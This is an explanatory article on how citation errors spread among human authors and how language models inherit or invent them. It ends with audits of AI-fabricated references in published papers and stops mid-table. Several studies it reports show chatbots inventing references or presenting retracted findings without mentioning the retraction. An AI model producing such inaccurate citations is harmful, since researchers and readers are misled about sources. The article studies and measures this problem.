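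Other estimates of reading are less pessimistic. *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, reports that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 20% might be too low and suggested 50%, but it gives no calculation for that figure. Šigut and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2017 by studying how often ecologists call the Shannon–Wiener index, a measure of species diversity, by the wrong name "Shannon–Weaver". Their abstract, which Gwern reproduces in *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, an online collection of scholarly myths, suggests that almost 50% of authors had not read their sources. But an ecologist could have learned the wrong name as a student and kept using it after reading the right one.

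Robert Broadus had run a simpler test in 1983. In his book *Sociobiology*, the biologist Edward O. Wilson misquoted the title of a pair of articles by W. D. Hamilton. Broadus looked at 148 later papers that cited both the book and the articles, and found the same wrong title in 23% of them. Simkin and Roychowdhury's first calculation also gave 23%, but their figure is the share that read the source, while Broadus's is the share that copied the citation.

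Broadus doubted that these authors meant to deceive anyone. As Gwern explains, they could have padded their reference lists with Wilson's other references to Hamilton, but generally did not. Simkin and Roychowdhury object that the test assumes all copying was from Wilson's book. An author who copied the correct title from a third paper would be counted as having read the work. If that happened often, as Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect, 23% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all copying.

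### What authors admit

Researchers can also ask authors what they read, although authors have a reason to appear careful. *Literature practices* (Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos, 2019) surveyed first authors who had published in five psychology and education journals in 2016. The survey received 112 usable responses, a response rate of about 27%. Of the 104 who answered the question, 80 (76.9%) said they had not read all their cited sources in full. About a third (33 of 103) had cited secondary sources they had read only in part or not at all.

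These are percentages of authors, not of citations. Someone who skimmed one source out of sixty counts toward the 76.9%, and reading only the results section of a paper is quite different from never opening it. The one-third figure is closer to what Simkin and Roychowdhury were trying to measure, but it is hard to reconcile with authors copying 80% of their citations unread, because then practically every author would have done so several times in the same article. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit it, but we would also expect this gap if, as the Princeton blogger suspected, many copied references are to papers that the authors had read.

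*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger survey of how well authors know the papers they cite, with answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in 15 fields. Respondents said that 54% of the references had little or no influence on their research choices. They may still have read those papers, since a researcher can study a paper closely without changing their research choices.

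The same survey gives some evidence on whether twelve famous papers are representative of the rest. Authors reported knowing highly cited papers better, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale for each tenfold increase in citations. This is evidence against the prediction that citers are more likely to have read obscure papers. But the difference is small, and an author who found an obscure paper directly may still have read it superficially.

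The misprint method is also becoming outdated. The twelve papers appeared between 1969 and 1989, when authors typed many references by hand. Software now fetches the details from databases, and Gwern points out that this would reduce the number of misprints even if authors read no more than before. Authors do still copy references. In 2012 an editorial in a psychology journal miscited a well-known article by Robert Rosenthal as "An introduction to the file drawer problem". *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a post on the Groningen blog Mindwise, reports that 21 other papers then used the same wrong title. The editorial had 955 citations by 2019, so this example is a poor guide to how often authors copy.

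### From copied references to copied claims

A wrong page number does little damage, even in 78 papers, but it matters more if authors also copy claims about what the reference shows. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a small study in which Hoerman and Nowicke followed a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset that Jonathan and Stephen Cole had quoted with three distortions. Of the seven papers they found that cited the Coles and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions.

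Pavlovic and colleagues looked for such chains in their study of highly cited biomedical articles. According to the abstract that Gwern reproduces, they attributed one fifth of the inaccurate citations to authors who seemed to have copied them from earlier papers. The true share may be higher, because copying is easiest to recognise when the wording or the mistake is distinctive. Still, their result suggests that many of the errors come from authors misreading or misremembering the source themselves.

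Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) studied the question on a larger scale in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, using a computer to compare sentences. From about 42 million papers, a classifier picked out sentences that report a finding from a single cited source. A second classifier picked out the results and conclusions in the cited paper. A model trained on human-annotated examples then scored how closely two sentences matched, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones. Since authors rarely indicate which sentence they are citing, Chen and colleagues kept the highest score of any sentence in the source and called it the citation's *fidelity*. Fidelity was about 3.5 for most of the 13 million sentence pairs.

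A low fidelity score does not always indicate a quotation error, because a fair but very general summary can score lower than a detailed sentence with one serious mistake. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the cited study found that playing music and talking to a baby before birth was "associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. The citing authors wrote that this "might prevent" autistic traits. The pair scored 4.15, although a strict human grader could object that an association is no evidence of prevention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not directly measure miscitation. As one would expect of a fidelity measure, though, it is higher when authors cite their own work or papers that are free to read.

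They then tested for a "telephone effect", named after the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes between players. They assembled about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year that cited the same claim in an original paper, A. One paper in each pair cited only A, while the other also cited an intermediary, B, which cited A. Fidelity to A was 0.06 points lower in the papers that also cited B. Among those papers, fidelity was also lower when B's account of A was less faithful.

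A difference of 0.06 is very small on a scale from 1 to 5. Authors who cite B may not have relied on its account of A, so the effect on those who did could be larger. It could also be smaller or absent, because the matching covered only field and year. For example, papers that cite intermediaries may have longer reference lists and summarise each source more briefly. The link between B's fidelity and the later paper's also doesn't show that one caused the other, since some findings are harder to restate than others. The study supports the idea that claims drift as authors pass them on, but the average drift it found is slight, far less than in the best-known cases.

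### The opioid letter

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about 39,946 hospital inpatients. *A cautionary tale*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reproduces the letter's finding that of 11,882 patients who received at least one narcotic, only four with no history of addiction developed a reasonably well-documented addiction. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

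Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues later examined 608 citations of the letter. The Daily Beast reports that 439 of them (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8%) left out that the patients were in hospital. The omission matters because short, supervised opioid use is a poor guide to the risks of taking opioids at home for years. CBS News quotes one author who went further and wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

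Some of these authors probably never read the letter. But the letter does describe addiction as rare, and an author who had read it and wanted to reassure doctors had a motive to leave out the hospital setting. The case is better evidence of how authors drop a claim's qualifications as they repeat it than of how many never read the source.

KCUR (2017) reported that Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. The promotion of opioids could also have led more authors to cite the letter. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes that citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin came on the market. The journal eventually attached a warning to the letter, which Becker, in a *BMJ* editorial, calls an unprecedented step.

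### The Newcastle–Ottawa commentary

Most authors who cited the opioid letter exaggerated its conclusion, but nearly all who cited Andreas Stang's 2010 critical commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale reversed its conclusion. The commentary had 1,250 citations by the end of 2016. Stang, Jonas and Poole (2018), in *Case study in major quotation errors*, examined a random sample of 100. Of these, 96 were systematic reviews, and 94 of the 96 (98%) misrepresented the commentary.

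Stang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of these authors had not read it, which is hard to dispute. How the authors came to cite it is less clear. The scale's designers had published only a web page about it, not a peer-reviewed paper. An author looking for a journal article to cite for the scale could easily find the commentary in PubMed, the main database of medical literature, where it appeared without an abstract. Many authors could therefore have made the same mistake without copying from one another.

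The citation network is consistent with both explanations. By October 2017, Stang and colleagues had found 1,856 articles citing the commentary, but only 486 citations between those articles. At least 1,370 of them therefore cited none of the others, although their authors could have copied from a paper without citing it. Nine influential articles each had six or more citations from within the network. The most cited, with 26, quoted the commentary correctly, but that evidently was not enough to stop the error.

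This limits what we can infer from repeated errors in general. Copying is usually the best explanation when many papers share an arbitrary misprint, but authors may arrive at the same misreading independently, for example because of a missing abstract or a misleading title.

### An article that nobody wrote

Authors have even cited an article that does not exist. Elsevier made up the reference Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton (2000), "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format their reference lists. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced 398 citations of it in the Web of Science.

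Nearly 90% of the citations were in conference papers. Most of them were there because conference organisers gave authors a template that included the sample reference, and some authors forgot to delete it. Nearly two thirds of the conference papers had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series. Fewer than 0.5% of the almost 85,000 papers published in that series contained the mistake.

A forgotten template entry does harm only if a sentence in the paper points to it. Anne-Wil Harzing opened 12 of the 20 most cited papers with the reference and found that 8 used it to support a statement on a completely unrelated subject. She suspects a combination of numbered references and faulty typesetting software, but numbering alone could cause this. If the forgotten entry stays at the top of the list, every "[1]" in the text points to Van der Geer instead of the source the author intended. The result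 looks like a quotation error based on an imaginary source, even though the author may have read the right paper and represented it accurately.

In a follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) found that the total had passed 500. She could open 11 of the 19 journal articles that had cited the reference since the start of 2018, and 8 of these attached it to an unrelated statement. In 6 of those 8, it was the first entry in the list. ChatGPT did not appear until 2022, so a chatbot that cites Van der Geer today may well have learned the reference from published papers.

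## What a model learns from training text that contains citation errors

A chatbot makes an *inherited error* when it repeats an error from its training text, such as citing Van der Geer because published papers do, and an *invented error* when it cites a work that no text ever mentioned. Whether a model inherits an error depends largely on how much of the relevant text contains it, so popular misreadings are much more likely than scattered misprints to appear in a model's answers.

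### From a wrong citation to a habit

Suppose 1,000 passages in the training text cite the nap trial by Varga and Lindqvist. The correct first page, 201, appears in 960 of them, and the other 40 give 291. Suppose also that the naps lowered blood pressure only in people who already had high blood pressure. This restriction appears in 200 passages, while the other 800 cite the trial as showing a benefit for older adults in general.

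In pretraining, the model pays a penalty each time it reaches the page number, which is larger the less probability it gave to the number in the passage. If it gives 201 the probability *p* and 291 the rest, its average penalty over the 1,000 passages is

−0.96 log *p* − 0.04 log(1 − *p*)

The average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.96, where it is 0.17. A model that was almost certain of the correct page (*p* = 0.999) would have an average loss of 0.28, because its loss on each of the 40 misprints would be so high. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, including the misprints. By the same calculation, it pushes the probability of the overgeneralised claim towards 80%.

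The model's output then depends on how the software chooses from these probabilities. It can sample in proportion to them or always take the most likely continuation. Most chatbots fall between the two, using a setting called *temperature*. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the more likely options.

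| How the model picks | Wrong page (4% of mentions) | Overgeneralised claim (80% of mentions) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the text (*T* = 1) | 4% | 80% |
| At temperature 0.5 | 0.2% | 94% |
| Always the likeliest | 0% | 100% |

Settings that make a model more consistent thus remove its rare errors and reinforce its common ones. Both columns are realistic for well-known papers. Under 5% of citations to the physics paper that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied contained a misprint of any kind, while four in five papers that cited the opioid letter left out the hospital setting.

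The human error rate therefore does not determine the model's, even in this idealised case. Suppose 17% of all citations misrepresent their source. If every claim is wrong in 17% of its mentions, a model that always picks the most likely continuation makes no errors. If the errors are concentrated in claims that are wrong in 51% of their mentions, the same model is wrong about a third of the time. To predict the model's error rate, we would need to know how errors cluster around particular claims. The surveys of quotation errors do not measure this, since they sample citations of many different sources.

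### Where real models depart from the counts

A language model predicts each word from the words before it, not from a tally of all passages, so it may repeat an error that is rare overall but is the majority version in one field. If sleep researchers cite the correct page, 201, and nutrition researchers have copied the misprint, 291, from one another, the model may give 201 in a text about sleep and 291 in a text about diet.

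A page number has one correct form, but authors can express the restriction to people with high blood pressure in dozens of ways. If most authors who omit the restriction use the same stock sentence, that sentence could be the most likely continuation even if those authors were a minority. The training text may also include the trial's original report, but the penalty gives that report no more weight per word than a passage that misreports it.

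The counts also matter only if the model has seen the reference often enough to learn it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports tests of small models (172 to 432 million parameters) on facts grouped by how often they occurred in the text. The models were right on 77–84% of the facts that occurred at least 1,024 times, but on only 15–19% of the rarer ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern in OLMo, an openly documented model, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it correctly. Few papers are cited close to a thousand times. For most references, a model has probably learned neither the correct page nor the misprint, so any page number it gives is a guess.

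*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) counts references among the facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues build on this to estimate how often a model will get such facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays right after pretraining. If a reference appears only once and contains a misprint, the model has no correct version to learn from.

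Kalai and colleagues note that later stages of training reduce some of the errors that models copy from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This may help with well-known mistakes, but developers can hardly train a model against a misreading they have never heard of. Later training also makes the model's probabilities reflect the training text less closely. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that its confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. The idealised example therefore describes a freshly pretrained model better than a finished chatbot.

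### Training on contradictory answers

The idealised model does not favour true statements over false ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training leads real models to do so. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, like scattered misprints. In the other, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed a single false rule, like a popular misreading.

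Krestnikov then measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that reproduced the proportions in the training text would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors in that text were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When the errors followed a single false rule, the model gave it 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters gave it 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with the false rule.

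When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models mostly followed it. They rated the false solution more likely in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong. Both figures would be 100% if the models always favoured the more common rule, so the majority had somewhat less influence than in the idealised example.

Random errors also have a disadvantage unrelated to truth. Their probability is split among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one even when its probability is below half. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems when they always chose the most likely continuation, while models trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. Misprints have the same disadvantage, since a page number can be wrong in many ways.

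The experiment is a limited guide to citations. The modest preference for correct solutions may exist only because the problem helps to predict the solution, whereas nothing about the nap trial helps a model predict that the paper starts on page 201. So there is little reason to expect a model to filter out wrong page numbers, beyond the effect of each number's frequency in the training text. The result for consistent errors may carry over better. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", and trained models on equal amounts of true and altered text. The models assigned the true paragraph a higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs. But consistency alone does not guarantee that an error survives, because models favored the correct solution over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

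A text's style also affects how much a model learns from it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented biographies of 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles. They further trained the pretrained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on five texts for each set. The model then gave the facts from newspaper-style texts the higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons with novel-style texts and 60.7% of comparisons with social media posts. Facts from correctly spelled texts had the higher probability in 59.5% of comparisons with misspelled ones.

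Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to made-up newspapers and varied how often other texts supported each newspaper's facts. The model came to favour the newspaper with more support, even on people whom no other text mentioned. Frequency is not the only influence, since a claim in formal articles can outweigh a conflicting claim in the same number of blog posts. This preference might help against errors in casual web pages, but it is less likely to help against quotation errors in journals, because they appear in formal, well-spelled prose and a popular misreading agrees with most of the texts around it.

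After training, repetition can also override a model's preference for more credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) asked 13 models to answer questions using conflicting documents. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information was enough to reverse this preference. A system that retrieves ten articles with the same misquotation and one that quotes the source correctly could therefore favour the misquotation.

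### References from memory

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to cite five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics without access to outside sources, then looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Only 15 were correct in every detail. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

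OpenAI does not publish its training text, so Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its reference appears there. The model's references were more accurate for highly cited papers. On Niimi's scale from 0 (made up) to 2 (fully correct), references with above-median citation counts averaged 1.25, compared with 0.73 for the rest. Among references to real papers, the logarithm of the citation count correlated at 0.75 with how closely the reference matched the true record.

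Niimi identified two thresholds. At about 90 citations, the model begins to shift from composing a plausible reference to recalling a real one. Above 1,248 citations, according to Niimi, it reproduces references almost word for word. The second threshold is doubtful, because 1,248 is just the lowest citation count in a group of near-perfect references. Niimi's own examples include a paper with 12,218 citations for which the model gave the wrong year, venue and pages, and one with 3,143 citations for which it gave the wrong authors. Near-perfect recall seems to become possible at around a thousand citations but isn't guaranteed even at ten thousand.

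The model's accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with a paper's citation count, but the model almost always got co-authors and journal names wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Its volume and page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a paper's title and first author in running text but seldom give the other details outside a reference list.

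Publication years had no relationship with citation counts. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is that the model was prompted for "recent" papers and given a sample entry dated 2023. The four faulty references that Niimi compares in detail with the real ones are all dated 2023, but the real papers are older.

Some of the errors seem to come from mixing up correct references. For "Generative adversarial networks", a well-known article by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, the model listed the right authors but gave a title that ended in "A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow had written another paper with almost the same title, and other authors had published surveys of the subject. The model could have made this mistake even if its training text had contained no misprints.

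Web search helps, but when Rao and Callison-Burch tested three newer models that could search the web, only 50.9% of the references were fully correct.

### Copying human citing habits

Models also learn from the literature which papers to cite. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers, along with details such as authors and venue, and asked it to suggest references from memory. They mapped how the suggested papers cite one another and did the same for the real reference lists. A program using only the shape of these networks could tell GPT-4o's lists from the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified lists of random papers from the same field about 90% of the time. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similar.

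GPT-4o's reference lists do not fully resemble human ones. Using the content of titles and abstracts, Mobini and colleagues could identify GPT-4o's lists 93% of the time. About 6% of its suggestions were published after the paper that was supposed to cite them. Earlier work by the same group found that models favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do. They also favour recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues. But according to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), biases by ethnicity, gender and country are weaker in models' suggestions than in real citations.

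Part of the preference for highly cited papers could be a side effect of which papers models remember. Researchers can look up citation counts only for references that exist, and models are more likely to produce a real reference when the paper is famous. Excluding made-up references would therefore raise the average citation count even if models had no preference for famous papers.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by giving the models real papers to choose from. Each prompt offered 30 papers drawn at random from a fixed set of 120, without showing which were already widely cited. All the models concentrated their citations on a few papers far more than chance would produce, and they never cited some of the others. Experts who completed 53 of the same prompts showed no comparable effect. Recall of memorized references cannot explain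 this result. The experiment shows that the models favour the same papers, but these need not be the papers that human authors cite most.

This bias could make inherited quotation errors more common. Second-hand accounts most outnumber the original when a paper is widely cited, so a model that cites such papers more often than human authors do has more chances to repeat popular misreadings of them.

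Training text may affect which statements a model selects as needing a source. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked people and models which sentence in a pair from Wikipedia should have a citation. Wikipedia's editors had marked some sentences "Citation needed". People chose the marked sentence 58.7% of the time, Llama 70B 74.8%, DeepSeek 73.5% and GPT-5 68.6%. Ando and Harada attribute the difference to training on Wikipedia, where the label is very common.

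That is plausible, but they did not inspect any training data. Models may pick out the same unsupported-looking sentences as Wikipedia's editors without having memorised any labels. Some of the marked sentences were also medical, and both people and models are especially likely to favour citations for those. Two of the larger models, Mistral Large (61.2%) and Command R+ (60.4%), were close to the human rate, although they were presumably trained on Wikipedia too. If the habit does come from training text, something in their training must have corrected it.

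### Retracted findings

A journal's retraction of a paper comes after people have written about it, so retractions can be used to test whether a late correction outweighs a large body of earlier text. They are not a direct test of inherited quotation errors, because a citation can accurately represent a retracted paper.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models had no web access, but journals had retracted all the articles at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, compared with 16% for Gemma 3 27B and 12% for DeepSeek R1. Even when the models were right, the reasons they gave were often wrong. They made false claims of retraction in only about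 0.1% of their answers about other articles.

The three models tended to recognise the same articles. All three identified 14 of the 161, when independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such case. As Thelwall argues, this suggests that they learned about these retractions from overlapping training text. It also fits the idea that models learn of a correction only when enough people write about it. Some failures may have a simpler cause, which is that the models judged only the title and abstract instead of recalling what they had learned in training. They often answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction.

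A model can also learn about a retraction and not mention it. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) describe an earlier test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, ChatGPT also reported some retracted findings as true.

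Chat services do somewhat better, although some can search the web, which makes their results harder to trace to training. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked a question of the form "Which study concludes that …?" about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in about half of all 93 answers. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it made up a reference in 82 answers. The questions invited the models to name the retracted paper, so the 74 answers are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would cite such papers unprompted.

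Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use by asking nine free AI tools for overviews of the topics of 15 retracted articles. Depending on the tool, between 13% and 53% of the overviews included the retracted article without a warning. The three tools designed for research were among the worst, at 40% to 53%. Labenbacher and colleagues could not determine whether the fault lay in the databases the tools searched or in the models.

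### A nonsense phrase with a known history

The clearest documented case of an error passing from published text to a model's output involves a phrase rather than a citation, "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a published paper in 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then suggested that it came from a badly digitised 1959 article, in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

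*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) points to a second source of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". It appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a translation error, as the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. The publisher Elsevier initially defended it as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, but later issued a correction.

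Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them fragments of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded from public information about the models' training data that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

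This is good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase from its training data, since it is hard to see why else a model would complete those passages with a nonsense term. It is less certain that the phrase came through Common Crawl. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so it could also have memorised a rare phrase that was in GPT-2's training data but that GPT-2 did not retain.

The case also shows that whether a model repeats an error depends on context. The test used the papers' own words as prompts, and in the training text those words are followed by the nonsense version. A model that went by overall frequency would instead have written "scanning electron microscopy", which is vastly more common. The test therefore shows that the models stored the error, but not how often they would produce it in response to an ordinary question. A wrong citation could likewise appear only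 when a user's question resembles the passages that contain it.

### The missing estimate

None of these researchers measured what share of a model's citation errors comes from human citation errors. Niimi compared the references with the correct records but not with the misprints in circulation, so a wrong page number counted the same whether GPT-4.1 had learned it from a misprint or made it up.

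A rough comparison suggests that only a small share of a model's bibliographic errors are copied from its training text. In Niimi's test, 85 of the model's 100 references had at least one mistake, while under 5% of citations of the 1973 physics paper had a misprinted volume, page or year. The two figures cover different fields and different details, and computer-science papers often exist in several versions that are easy to confuse. Even so, copying could account for most of the model's errors only if people made far more such mistakes in computer science than in physics.

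Even a rough comparison is impossible for quotation errors, because Niimi asked for references without attaching them to any claims, and the tests with retracted papers mainly checked whether models recognised or disclosed the retraction, not whether they represented the findings accurately. If the reasoning in the idealised example holds, models are most likely to inherit popular misreadings, but none of these studies counted them.

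## Counting the AI-made references now entering the literature

The citation errors in older training text were all made by people, but newer text also contains references that chatbots invented and authors published without checking. The next models will train on this newer text. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers added to four large collections in 2025 contain 146,932 such references. That is a small share of all references, but it is growing quickly. These invented references make recent papers a poor sample for measuring how often people miscite.

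### Subtracting the ordinary errors

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references they could not match to a known title, and compared that share before and after chatbots came into wide use. They did not classify individual references, because databases also lack some real works and nothing in an invented reference proves whether a person or a chatbot made it up.

The researchers collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers were preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN (a server for social science, law and the humanities), plus a 10% sample of recent journal articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. A program searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%.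 Correcting badly extracted titles and searching again brought the share down to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if there was a clear match or if several papers had cited the same title.

Some real works remained unmatched even then, because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues use that share as the baseline for ordinary error and count only the excess as AI-made. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That month's excess was 12,738 references, including 8,140 in PubMed Central, a figure apparently scaled up from the sample. The estimate of 146,932 for the whole year assumes the trend continued until December.

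A smaller study has the numbers needed to work through such a subtraction and compare the result with a check by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three computational-linguistics conferences held in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 1,035 of 7,236 papers (14.3%) had at least one reference that their program could not match. At the same rate, about 1,517 of the 10,606 papers from 2025 would have had one. The actual number was 1,915, so

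excess = 1,915 − 0.143 × 10,606 ≈ 398 papers

Sakai and colleagues then checked all the flagged papers by hand and confirmed a non-existent reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the 2024 rate, there would have been 29 such papers in 2025, so the confirmed increase is 246 papers. The subtraction also shows an increase, but its figure is about 60% higher.

Some of the difference may be invented references that the manual check accepted, since Sakai and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Another part may be very new works that papers cited before the databases had indexed them. Zhao and colleagues searched more thoroughly, which should reduce this problem. But a baseline from before 2023 cannot rule it out for papers from August 2025, because the databases had little time to index their newest sources.

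An excess is also no basis for accusing a particular author. In this example, only one in seven of the papers that the program flagged in 2025 contained a reference confirmed not to exist.

### Who made the excess, and how much of it survives

The link to AI is circumstantial but fairly strong. Across arXiv's subfields, Zhao and colleagues found more excess references where abstracts had more linguistic signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release and well after researchers started using chatbots for writing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise was delayed because AI search and research assistants, which supply references as well as prose, arrived later.

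Most of the affected papers mix a few non-existent references into a mostly real list, which makes the non-existent ones hard for a reviewer to notice. On arXiv, the share of papers with at most a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. A few fraudulent papers full of invented references therefore don't account for the totals.

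Few of these references disappear before publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. If the program failed to match some real references, invented ones probably survive somewhat less often than this, because authors had no reason to delete the real ones.

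### Why the count in The Lancet is so much lower

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published another large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the idea came from a near miss in which a chatbot added a non-existent reference to a commentary and a journal editor questioned it. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team examined 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central since January 2023. The share of papers with a non-existent reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

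Both audits found that the problem is growing fast, but their totals differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 non-existent references in just over three years, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 non-existent references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were non-existent, a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

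The main reason is probably that the two teams checked different references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that, of 125.6 million references, Topaz and colleagues verified only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier. Their system compared each reference with the record its identifier led to, and searched for the title elsewhere if the two did not match. A fabricated article has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the system could catch a reference to one only if the reference carried another article's identifier.

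Most invented references presumably carry no identifier, so they would be among the 28.5 million that the team did not check. If all of the excess that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central were in that group, about 1.2% of the group would be invented, which is not implausible. Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two audits in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and write that references with a DOI, a general identifier for publications, also qualified for the *Lancet* check. That would not change the argument much, since an invented article has no DOI of its own either.

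The teams also counted differently. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references that had failed every check, and estimated that 91% of them did not exist. They did not estimate how many their system had missed, so their total is best read as a minimum. The figure from Zhao and colleagues is a better guide to the overall scale but is less certain, because it depends on a baseline that may have shifted. Topaz and colleagues also caution that their audit does not establish what caused the rise. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, could have contributed.

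### Audits of smaller fields

Researchers have also found increases in smaller collections of papers. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran 2.2 million citations from eight AI and computer-security conferences through a program, then checked the 2,530 flagged citations by hand, which took 16 people about a month. Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly* (2026) reports on an investigation by the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University's Data School of more than 136,000 articles from Dutch universities.

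| Audit | Papers | Share with a faulty reference, earlier | Share with a faulty reference, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
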